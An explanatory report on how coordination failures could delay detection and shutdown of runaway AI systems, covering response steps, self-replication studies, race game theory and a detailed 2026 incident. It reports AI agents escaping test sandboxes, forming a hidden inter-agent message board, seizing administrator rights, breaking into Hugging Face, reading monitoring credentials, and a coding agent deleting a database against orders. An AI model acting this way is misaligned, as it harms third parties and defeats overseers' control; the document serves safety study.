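# Coordination failure as a route to AI catastrophe: detecting threats in time and shutting systems down

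## From first warning to shutdown: the steps and how each can fail

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies increasingly build agents, which are AI models connected to tools that let them take actions on computers over many steps. An agent can write and run code, log in to services and start other programs with little supervision. If an agent begins to do serious harm, people have to notice, work out what is happening and stop it. Those people rarely all belong to one organisation. One company trained the model, another may rent out the computers it runs on, a third may own the building that houses them, and a government may hold the power to order a shutdown.

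A coordination failure is an outcome that is worse for everyone than one they could have reached by acting together. With AI, the worry is that a catastrophe could happen even though someone had seen the danger and the means of stopping it existed. Most AI safety research deals with the earlier stage of building systems that behave as intended. Gruetzemacher (2026) points out in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that very little work explores what to do once a system is operating outside human control, and that the most relevant studies are only about a year old.

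### The argument in five premises

1. A dangerous AI system appears and starts to run. This can happen by accident, as at OpenAI in 2026.
2. Signs of the danger exist, and people are in a position to observe them.
3. People recognise the signs late, or those who recognise them do not tell the others who could act.
4. Those who must act do not act together.
5. Meanwhile the system passes the point at which anyone can still stop it.

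The conclusion is that a catastrophe occurs even though everyone involved would have preferred to avoid it and, for a while, could have. This conclusion depends on all five premises, and people dispute several of them.

The most basic dispute is about the dangerous system itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says the most severe cases require a system that is capable of undermining human control, has a propensity to do so, and is deployed where it has the opportunity. Some experts think human extinction could follow. Others reply that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The reply about monitoring disputes the third premise but not the first.

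If the second premise were false, and a system gave no sign of danger until it was too late to stop, better communication between companies and governments would not help, and the failure would be technical. The same assessment found that models now regularly identify test prompts as tests, which makes good behaviour under testing weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

Organisations and countries can fail to act together even when they share an interest in preventing AI incidents, because they may have no way to contact each other and no rules about who must warn whom. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, produced by a meeting of more than 100 participants from 13 countries, holds that no organisation or country benefits when AI incidents occur. But Goldstein, in *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, a 2026 commentary for the Council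 on Foreign Relations, noted that the United States had no federal standards for reporting on AI safety and that concrete international agreements did not exist. A developer may also see the danger and still have commercial reasons to carry on.

### What counts as loss of control

The RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as a situation in which human oversight "fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The word "adequately" leaves room for judgement, and other definitions draw the line in quite different places. The choice of definition affects, for instance, what the authorities hear about under California's Senate Bill 53, which lists loss of control among the critical safety incidents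 that developers of the most capable models should report.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, show how far apart two carefully negotiated definitions of loss of control can be. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The *International AI Safety Report*, in the edition they examined, required that there be no clear path to regaining control. In one real case, a coding agent wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. This fits the European definition, since nobody was reliably directing the agent, but not the report's, since regaining control was simple. The report's 2026 edition loosens the requirement slightly, so that regaining control must be impossible or extremely costly.

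*The Missing Boundary* (2026) uses a much broader test. An agent's run counts as loss of control if the agent takes an action its operator did not authorise, the action observably changes the outside world, and no safeguard interrupts the change. Intentions do not matter. An investigator could apply this test from logs alone, but it puts a trivial unauthorised edit in the same class as a disaster.

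Grades of severity are one way out of this. Stix and colleagues propose three:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage or suffering. Containing it is difficult and perhaps very costly, but possible.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as can be, such as human extinction.

To arrive at these grades, they reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios of loss of control, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. They rated each scenario on severity (how many people it affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). Deviation becomes bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in damage, a figure adapted from a US government threshold for cyberattacks of national importance. All 12 scenarios exceed it, the smallest at $30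 billion, and four end in extinction.

For want of better data, Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both axes. An incident that has done little damage so far but is already very hard to stop therefore has no separate place on their graph, even though an early response would matter most for that kind of incident. Their account of persistence is more useful than their measurement of it. They list missing technical knowledge, limited resources and coordination failures among the things that can make a harm hard to interrupt. On that view, an event's grade can change as it unfolds, because slow or divided responders can turn a deviation into something worse.

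### The steps of a response, and who holds them

A response requires six steps. The table lists who is usually responsible for each one, but in a particular incident it may be someone else or nobody.

| Step | What has to happen | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Something observable departs from the normal, such as an odd log entry or an unexplained computing bill | Developer, cloud provider, or the victim |
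| Recognition | Someone able to act understands that the signal means danger | Developer's safety and security staff |
| Attribution | Investigators work out who or what is behind the event: a state, a criminal group, an AI system | Developer, security firms, government agencies |
| Decision | Someone with authority orders a halt and accepts what it will cost | Developer's executives, or a government |
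| Execution | Operators stop the running copies, or cut their network connections or power | Developer, cloud provider, data-centre operator |
| Check | Someone confirms that no copy is still running and that none can restart | Developer and cloud provider; for copies elsewhere, often nobody |

Detection delay is the time between the start of dangerous activity and its recognition by someone able to act. It can be long even when the developer holds all the records. In July 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed three incidents it had found by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The scan relied on an AI agent's search and missed a set of transcripts. In August, while assembling material for the outside evaluator METR, Anthropic found that set, which contained a fourth incident from January.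 The company had held the record of that incident for about seven months. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

Outsiders are worse placed than developers to detect a threat. Somani and colleagues observe that detection depends on developers' own tests and monitoring, with limited checking by independent evaluators. They also found no clear threshold in the industry's safety frameworks for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, so an engineer who recognises the danger may have no agreed point at which to alert others.

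Attribution affects what responders should do straight away. Gruetzemacher separates accidental loss of control, for example several AI systems reacting to one another faster than people can follow, from adversarial loss of control, in which a system works against the attempt to stop it. For accidents he recommends circuit breakers, automatic halts like those on stock exchanges, which operators can reset quickly. Against an adversary he recommends measures that grow in severity and stay in force until someone has verified that the threat is gone. If responders mistake an adversary for an accident, they will switch everything back on too early, while the opposite mistake will keep useful services down unnecessarily.

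The decision may have to come from a government, and some governments have begun to prepare for that. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 put AI security incidents on the same monitoring list as earthquakes and infectious diseases. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined how the US federal government could better detect and prepare for AI emergencies, with loss of control as one of their three scenarios.

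*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses a method from safety engineering that helps locate where a response failed. It treats oversight as a loop between a controller and the process under control, which can break down in four ways. The controller may have correct information and still make the wrong decision. It may act on late or false information, in which case the fault lies in the signal or in recognition. Something may block a correct order before it takes effect. Or the order may arrive and the system may not respond as expected, which nobody will know unless someone checks. Each breakdown needs its own remedy. For example, better monitoring doesn't help when a correct order reaches a cloud provider where no one on duty has the authority to carry it out.

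### Why "unplug it" is not one action

A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. An operator runs the model by loading this file onto specialised chips, and serves many customers by running many copies, often in several data centres. Cutting the power to one building stops only the copies there. Copies elsewhere keep running, as do any programs that an agent has started on other machines. The stored files also remain, and anyone with access to one and enough computing power can restart the model. Shutdown means stopping every running copy and preventing a restart, which requires separate action in each place where the model is running or its weights are stored.

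Gruetzemacher sorts containment measures into three classes. The developer can deal with the problem alone only in the mildest class, where the harm is no greater than that of disrupting one data centre. The middle class involves shutting down groups of computers or whole cloud regions, or cutting networks, and it assumes that the authorities can reach the infrastructure the system depends on. The most severe involves shutting down critical infrastructure such as electrical power, with damage to medical, food and water supplies that could affect billions of people. He expects the difficulty to jump sharply after the mildest class, because an incident too large for one data centre will probably involve many sites, and rarely just two or three.

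Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that the largest models have to run in data centres, which makes it easier for their developers to monitor them and shut them down. Small models that anyone can download are harder to monitor and shut down because no company controls where they run.

Containment stops a system from spreading or doing further harm, but it does not amount to shutdown. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained system may lie dormant, with its weights stored in pieces on consumer devices, and may return once the authorities lift their restrictions. The final check therefore has to come before anyone restores the network, when the pressure to restore it is greatest.

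### What a delay costs: an illustration

Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. A simple calculation illustrates how much delay could matter, though it is not a forecast.

Suppose a system copies itself and the number of copies doubles every 24 hours. After a delay of *t* hours, the number has grown by a factor of 2^(*t*/24). A nine-day delay allows nine doublings, a 512-fold increase, so 100 copies become 51,200. A 30-minute delay allows an increase of about 1.5%, so 100 copies become about 101.

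The result depends heavily on the doubling time. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study from Anthropic, expect small models spreading over household devices to have a doubling time "of days". If that means three days, a nine-day delay allows an eightfold increase, which is still bad but far smaller than the 512-fold increase from doubling daily. The calculation also assumes that nobody removes any copies and that growth never slows. At one doubling a day, a single copy would become more than a billion within 30 days, and suitable machines would run out well before that. The calculation also ignores where the copies are, which may matter more than their number, since 512 copies in one data centre are easier to stop than 50 copies in 50 places under different owners.

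The example's most important assumption is that the system copies itself. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete, working copy of itself (weights, application code and software environment) on other machines without human supervision. Many researchers doubt that today's systems could sustain self-replication outside a laboratory. In earlier tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, leading models were good at obtaining computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto it and to keep their access. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still judged that models could not reliably complete key steps, such as passing cloud providers' identity checks, and that agents lost track of long tasks.

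Part of that judgement soon became outdated. By May, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) had shown freely downloadable models breaking into vulnerable servers and setting up working copies that did the same. According to an expert in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, the success rate of Anthropic's leading models at the whole sequence had risen from 6% to 81% within 12 months. In October, Zhou and Freeman reported that GLM-5.2, a larger open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had spread to all eight machines of a test network in four of five trials. Models small enough for cheap devices managed many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to close that gap by about the end of 2026.

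There is dispute over how far this result applies outside the laboratory. *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (The Dispute Index, 2026) notes that the machines in the October test had an open port that required no login, and that the model directing the copying ran on a separate server. The researchers themselves called the result an upper bound. Nolan reports that Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the researchers' own software had launched the programs with explicit instructions to spread. Both objections are reasonable. Copying onto a weakly defended machine is now within reach of several models, but to grow for nine days a system would also have to keep finding such machines and hold on to them while their owners tried to remove it.

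## Why developers who see a danger may still not stop

A developer can recognise a danger correctly and still decide not to halt. Halting means losing money and falling behind, and it may achieve little if rivals carry on. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when these pressures outweigh the reasons to stop.

### Five developers and a shared risk

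Suppose five developers are each working on a system that might escape control. Each gains *b* = 5 (in, say, billions of dollars) by continuing. Each one that continues has an independent probability *r* of causing a catastrophe, which would cost every developer *L* = 100, including any that had stopped. The numbers are illustrative.

Now take one developer, and suppose that *k* of the other four continue. Its own system makes a difference only if none of theirs causes the catastrophe, and the probability of that is (1 − *r*)^*k*. By continuing, the developer therefore adds *r*(1 − *r*)^*k* to the probability of catastrophe, and its expected loss grows by that amount times *L*. So it continues when

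*b* > *r*(1 − *r*)^*k* × *L*

| Risk per developer (*r*) | Added loss from continuing if nobody else does | Added loss if all four others do | Result for each if all continue (all stop = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0 | 1.8 | −4.6 |
| 6% | 6.0 | 4.7 | −21.6 |
| 10% | 10.0 | 6.6 | −36.0 |

At 2%, each developer gains 5 by continuing and adds about 2 to its own expected loss, whatever the others do, so all five continue. The probability that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is then 9.6%, and each is 4.6 worse off than if all had stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer's best choice leaves all of them worse off. A simple promise to stop doesn't solve it, because a developer that breaks the promise while the other four keep it ends up with 3 instead of 0.

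At 6%, a developer's best choice depends on what the others do. If two or fewer of them continue, the added loss is above 5 and the developer does better to stop. If three or four continue, the added loss is just below 5 and the developer does better to continue too. "All stop" and "all continue" are therefore both stable. This is an assurance game, or stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone. Every developer prefers that all stop, but each needs some assurance that enough of the others will. Little assurance is needed in this example, because a developer that thinks its rivals will decide independently should stop unless it puts each one's chance of continuing above about 74%.

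At 10%, each developer stops whatever the others do, and they need no agreement at all.

The assurance game applies here only from 5% to about 6.6%. The prisoner's dilemma applies from 5% down to about 1%, below which continuing is better even for the group. Above about 41%, "all continue" becomes stable again, because if the four others continue, a catastrophe is nearly 90% likely anyway and one more developer hardly changes that.

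Shared evidence about *r* can do as much as a treaty, by changing what developers believe about the risk rather than what they gain or lose by continuing. If an accident convinces all five that the risk is 10% when they had thought it was 2%, they will stop without inspectors or fines. If it only moves them from 2% to 4%, they will continue, even though their estimate of the risk has doubled. In the assurance game, each developer must also know that the others have seen the evidence, so a public warning is more effective than a private one. A developer that keeps an incident to itself delays the response and deprives its rivals of a reason to stop.

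### One optimist is enough

Real developers estimate *r* differently. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, lists some company heads' statements about the danger. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have given probabilities of 10% or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is "not zero".

Suppose the true risk is 10% per developer, and each of the five has a 10% chance of misjudging it so badly that it continues. The probability that at least one continues is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. With twenty developers, it is 88%. The others may well hold back, but everyone is again exposed to a 10% risk of catastrophe. In the assurance game, a single developer that underestimates the risk exposes everyone to the same danger, but it doesn't lead the others to continue, since the remaining two would do so only if three were already continuing.

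*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gave this problem its name. In its model, several people can each take an action that affects everybody. Each person estimates the action's value with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If the action is harmful, with a true value one standard deviation of those errors below zero, one person alone would take it 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one acts is about half, and with five it is 58%. Whether anyone acts depends on the most favourable estimate, which tends to be further above the true value when there are more people.

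Everyone in this model cares only about the common good, so taking profit out of AI development would not remove the problem. Profit presumably makes it worse, though, by giving each developer a motive to believe the lower estimate.

The same logic applies in reverse to a joint pause. When an action needs everyone's agreement, the party that thinks least of it can block it, as a single permanent member can block a resolution in the United Nations Security Council. A pause that requires all five developers to agree is no more likely than the consent of the most reluctant one.

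Bostrom and colleagues propose several remedies, including pooling evidence before anyone acts. People can also correct for the problem individually. Anyone who thinks an action looks worthwhile should ask what it means that nobody else has taken it, and demand a wider margin before acting. Under the paper's assumptions, each person in a group of four should act only if their estimate of the action's value exceeds one standard deviation of error, rather than zero. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, another forum post, emphasizes this point and argues that people mistake the curse for a flaw that afflicts any group, however its members reason.

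The group can also decide together whether to act. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety, and the moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975 produced guidelines. In the model, a majority vote does nearly as well as perfect knowledge would. But Bostrom and colleagues warn that if only those able to take the action can vote, the vote excludes anyone who judged it a bad idea early on and never developed the means. In AI that would exclude the most cautious companies, along with the public.

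They also note, as an objection to their own proposal, that Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. An engineer who warns outsiders about a dangerous system may be in the same position. A rule of deferring to colleagues therefore makes more sense for decisions to continue than for decisions to raise the alarm, where a false alarm usually does much less harm than a missed danger.

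### Racing to the precipice

In the five-developer model, a company chooses only whether to continue. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead assumes that somebody will build the first very powerful AI, and models how careful the winner would be.

Their model has *n* teams. Each has a capability between 0 and *μ*, with all values equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's system succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large *μ* means capability affects who wins much more than reducing safety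 does.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, every team chooses the safety level *s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. Cutting safety by a small amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *es*, so the expected gain is *εes*/*μ*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the cut only makes its own project more dangerous by *ε*, so the expected loss is *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*en*).

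If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again capped at 1, so weaker teams take more risk.

If all teams have full information, the leading team chooses a safety level of *s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team and *e* is the enmity between teams. At full enmity (*e* = 1), its safety level therefore equals its lead. If it chose a higher level, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety far enough to overtake it.

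The formulas give the following probabilities of disaster when *μ* = 2.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity never increases the danger, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing it by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. More teams usually mean more danger, but they can mean less when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the probability of disaster from 3.0% to 1.3%. The most capable team always wins in that case, so a reckless team can win only if every team is weak, which becomes less likely as teams are added.

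The result on information is the most surprising, and it is less general than the paper's abstract suggests. Disaster is least likely when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. But public knowledge of every team's capability is not always more dangerous than private knowledge. With two teams and both *e* and *μ* at 0.5, the probability of disaster is 67% when all capabilities are public and 78% when each team knows only its own.

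This is consistent with the case for sharing evidence about *r*, because teams in *Racing to the Precipice* learn who is ahead, while developers in the earlier example learn how dangerous the technology is. A rule that required companies to report accidents, but not how well their models perform, would in principle give developers evidence of danger without showing them who is ahead. In practice, an accident report often reveals both danger and capability, since a system that breaks out of its test environment must be capable of doing so.

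### What later models change

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two rivals in which luck also matters. A lead raises the chance of winning by an amount that depends on a parameter called decisiveness. When decisiveness is high, a tiny lead settles the race, and if enmity is also strong, public information is more dangerous than private, as in the earlier finding. When decisiveness is lower, private information is more dangerous, because rivals who discover a wide gap between them relax, and rivals who discover a narrow one gain too little by cutting corners. Greater decisiveness generally makes a race more dangerous.

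The Cold War missile race shows the harm that bad information can do. In 1957 the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile production, hoping that the United States would give up the competition. Instead, the United States believed it was behind and built faster. By 1961, when the United States learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also examine races in which the loser's carelessness, not just the winner's, can cause a disaster, as in the five-developer example. The more the loser's safety matters, the more dangerous the race becomes, because each side bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit.

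*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 paper by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, presents a model in which safety research can raise the total risk, because making a technology safer can tempt rivals to deploy versions they would otherwise have left alone. In the five-developer example, everyone stops at *r* = 10% and there is no risk. If research lowers *r* to 4%, everyone continues, and the probability of a catastrophe rises from zero to 18%. Safety research could still remove the problem altogether by bringing *r* close enough to zero, but a partial improvement may need to be accompanied by an agreement among developers.

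The same paper finds that a rival who is somewhat behind can be more dangerous than one who has caught up, if enmity is high and the rival is capable enough that it might win by gambling. If enmity is moderate or the rival is weak, it holds off unless it catches up. So a close race is not always the most dangerous, although *Racing to the Precipice* treats it as the worst case when capabilities are public.

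None of these models is a forecast, and nobody has measured enmity or decisiveness among AI companies. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND study of two competing countries, criticises *Racing to the Precipice* for leaving out the incentives behind players' investment decisions. In the RAND model, countries tend to accelerate when the gain from being first exceeds the perceived risk. When the perceived risk exceeds the gain, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

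### Do developers already bear the cost of accidents?

A company whose system causes a disaster will suffer too, so one might expect self-interest to keep it careful. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) takes this objection seriously, noting that drug companies also profit from being early but do not generally race to the bottom on safety. According to the paper, the most plausible explanation is that regulation, lawsuits and customers already penalize drug companies for their failures.

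They doubt that these pressures work as well for AI. Customers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, and regulators and developers may struggle to measure it. Much of the harm could fall on people who never bought the product. A company also cannot pay out more than it owns, so it may give too little weight to the largest disasters. In the five-developer example, suppose bankruptcy limits each company's loss to 40 instead of 100. At *r* = 10%, the added expected loss from continuing is then at most 4, which is less than the gain of 5, so the case in which everyone stopped voluntarily becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

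*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* bases its argument on the fact that bankruptcy can't protect company heads from a catastrophe that kills everyone. Suppose winning the race is worth *W*, a catastrophe is a loss of *D*, and *p* is the probability that the winner's system causes one. Once *p* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*), each side does better to pause than to build if the other pauses, which makes the race a stag hunt. That threshold is 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Above it, an agreement to pause needs no enforcement in principle, and the hard part is verifying that both sides have paused.

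The argument assumes that only the first system to arrive matters, so the risk is *p* whether one side builds or both do. If risks instead add up across developers, a total risk of 10% spread over five developers is about 2.1% each, which makes the earlier example a prisoner's dilemma. Two people can therefore agree on the total risk but disagree about which game the developers are playing. Another difficulty, raised by a commenter on the post, is that some leaders may hope powerful AI will save them from ageing and death, which would make winning worth far more to them personally.

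Askell and colleagues do not claim that a harmful race is inevitable. A late entrant can benefit by learning from the leader's mistakes. The researchers argue that companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust others to do the same, gain a good deal if all cooperate, lose little if they cooperate alone, gain little by exploiting others' restraint, and expect to suffer if all are careless. These conditions affect one another, so a company that is open about its work gives rivals a reason to be open too, and a breach of trust can spread from company to company.

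Companies can cooperate in this sense and still compete on price and performance, as long as they all keep to a minimum standard of safety. Industries have tried to enforce such standards themselves, with mixed results. Askell and colleagues compare the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants, with Responsible Care, a chemical industry programme. The nuclear scheme has the better reputation, perhaps because a government regulator backs it and can impose penalties.

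### Deciding in advance

Precommitment means deciding now what will trigger a stop later. It helps partly because the gain from continuing may be greatest when the warning arrives. A developer facing a 6% risk will stop if the gain from continuing is 5 and it trusts its rivals to stop too. But if a launch is near and the gain has grown to 7, it will continue whatever its rivals do.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* explains that a credible commitment by one party can also settle which of several stable outcomes the others choose. In the assurance game with five developers, if two have irrevocably stopped, each of the other three faces at most two rivals that continue, and at 6% it then does better to stop. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, the fifth developer still gains by continuing even if the other four have irrevocably stopped.

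In that case, a commitment to stop needs a penalty for breaking it. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a public registry where developers, cloud providers and government agencies would file "if-then" plans stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they would set aside. Companies might post bonds that they forfeit if they fail to act when a trigger is met. At *r* = 2%, a bond slightly above 3 would make stopping the better choice for every developer. That is less than the 5 each hopes to gain. Someone would still have to establish, quickly enough for the stop to matter, that the trigger had been met.

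Developers could also agree to stop only as long as everyone else does. At 2%, if all five credibly adopt this rule, nobody gains by breaking it, because the others would resume and the offender would end up at −4.6. But if one developer resumes through misjudgement, the other four resume too, which brings back all five risks instead of one. Mengesha notes that an Anthropic proposal allowed the company to lower required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without them, and calls this a relaxation of commitments. Such a clause deters rivals only if they expect to lose something by moving first; otherwise it just gives the company that wrote it an excuse.

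Companies have reasons to keep their triggers vague. Mengesha points out that ambiguity preserves their bargaining power with regulators and competitors, and that a false alarm is costly and creates pressure to relax the standard. But vagueness can also undermine cooperation. In experiments modelled on climate change, groups had to invest enough to avoid crossing a dangerous threshold. Cooperation collapsed when people did not know where the threshold was, even though they understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate.

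In 2018 OpenAI made a promise, cited by Askell and colleagues, to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The project had to be "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious", but the promise gave no test for either quality. OpenAI gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as an example of a typical trigger, but left the specifics to be worked out case by case. With wording this loose, a rival could not have been sure in advance when OpenAI would consider itself bound to stop.

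## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026

A developer can keep a promise to stop only if the people who would give the order know when to give it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble in May, June and early July, but they did not recognise what had happened until 20 July, a week after the break-in ended.

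Most of the details come from the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI, the company responsible for the incident, published on 26 August. Hugging Face and a team of outside investigators also published accounts. All three agree on the main events but not on the agents' motive.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a 898-task test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran them in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, without direct internet access. It left off some of the safeguards that its public products have, to measure the most the models could do. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. The agents got out through previously unknown flaws in a shared service that supplied them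 with software, and then used login details that other people had left exposed online.

### Warnings before the break-in

On 12 May, during a training run, an agent could not find a file it needed. It left a note in the shared service asking any other agent that found the file to upload it. OpenAI had meant these agents to work separately. The next day, other agents came across such notes and added their own, and the service gradually became a message board. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet from tasks in which OpenAI had blocked access to it, partly by using information on the board.

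Around that time, more than six weeks before the break-in, an internal team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board, but training continued. On 11 June OpenAI began training a new "highly persistent" model that could read the messages earlier models had left, as Willison reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), a summary of a talk the company gave at the Black Hat security conference.

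On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over the shared service. The next day, a Saturday, a monitoring tool flagged unusual scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the service as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

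OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. A plausible reason is that ExploitGym tests models by having them attack software, so signs of an attack during the test do not alone show that something has gone wrong. Staff had to judge whether the agents were attacking the wrong target, and a network scan may not have been enough to tell.

The agents kept their administrator rights for another week. Late on 4 July, a holiday in the United States, their activity overloaded the service and it went down. On 5 July responders found an unauthorised user account and other evidence that agents had taken control of the service. The responders took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw they had found and started a rebuilt version, which happened to erase the messages. They also told the software's developer about the flaw. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

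The restart was probably the most damaging decision in the sequence. Responders had repaired the service, but the research model had been in training while the message board and the route to the internet were open, and the repair did not change what the model had learned. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July (all times are UTC), and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

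According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the time that a message board existed, or why communication between agents mattered. An internal team had seen the board in late May, and responders had described it on 27 June, but this information had not reached the people deciding whether it was safe to restart.

### The break-in and how Hugging Face noticed it

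On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face login credentials and posted them on the message board. Early the next morning agents obtained confidential data from a Hugging Face server, and at 16:07 they ran their own commands on a Hugging Face server for the first time. In under 13 hours they went from running code in one place to having administrator access across several groups of servers. By the end they had run code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

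Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security signals, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits that system with connecting the signals that revealed the intrusion. The company's longer post-mortem, published on 27 July, is more critical. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, by the IT services firm noze, several layers of the security system had produced signals, but their priority stayed too low and nobody had a complete view of the attack while it was running. Both accounts can be true if the system connected the signals late. Hugging Face cut off the attackers' network access on 13 July, and the last action it recorded came at 14:14 that day, about 46 hours after the first command.

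Speed and timing both made the defenders' job harder. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, 44% of them from Saturday 11 July. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

The damage was limited. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym and a related test, according to the post-mortem's summary, which Schneier reproduces in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The agents also took credentials and some internal data, which Hugging Face had to replace or assess.

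Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial models from leading companies. The models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator submitting real attack code from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers, and it helped them do in hours what would usually have taken days. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted security teams wider access to its models. With such access in advance, Hugging Face could have used stronger models from the start, though it might still have preferred to keep stolen credentials on its own machines.

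### Two companies with half the evidence each

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. It said that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but that it did not know which model was involved. It had reported the incident to law enforcement. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected any of OpenAI's data.

The two companies were now discussing the same incident without realising that one of them had caused it. Hugging Face knew something had attacked it but not who was responsible, while OpenAI had a record of agents breaking rules but did not know they had harmed anyone outside the company.

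After 13 July, the agents turned back to OpenAI's own research systems. The next signal came at 12:03 on Sunday 19 July, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials there. Nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face. While responders investigated, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert, and gained administrator control of a research cluster. Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37.

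OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, largely by chance. Its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them in response to the break-in, and that the address of OpenAI's package service had appeared in its own investigation. OpenAI publicly acknowledged its role on 21 July.

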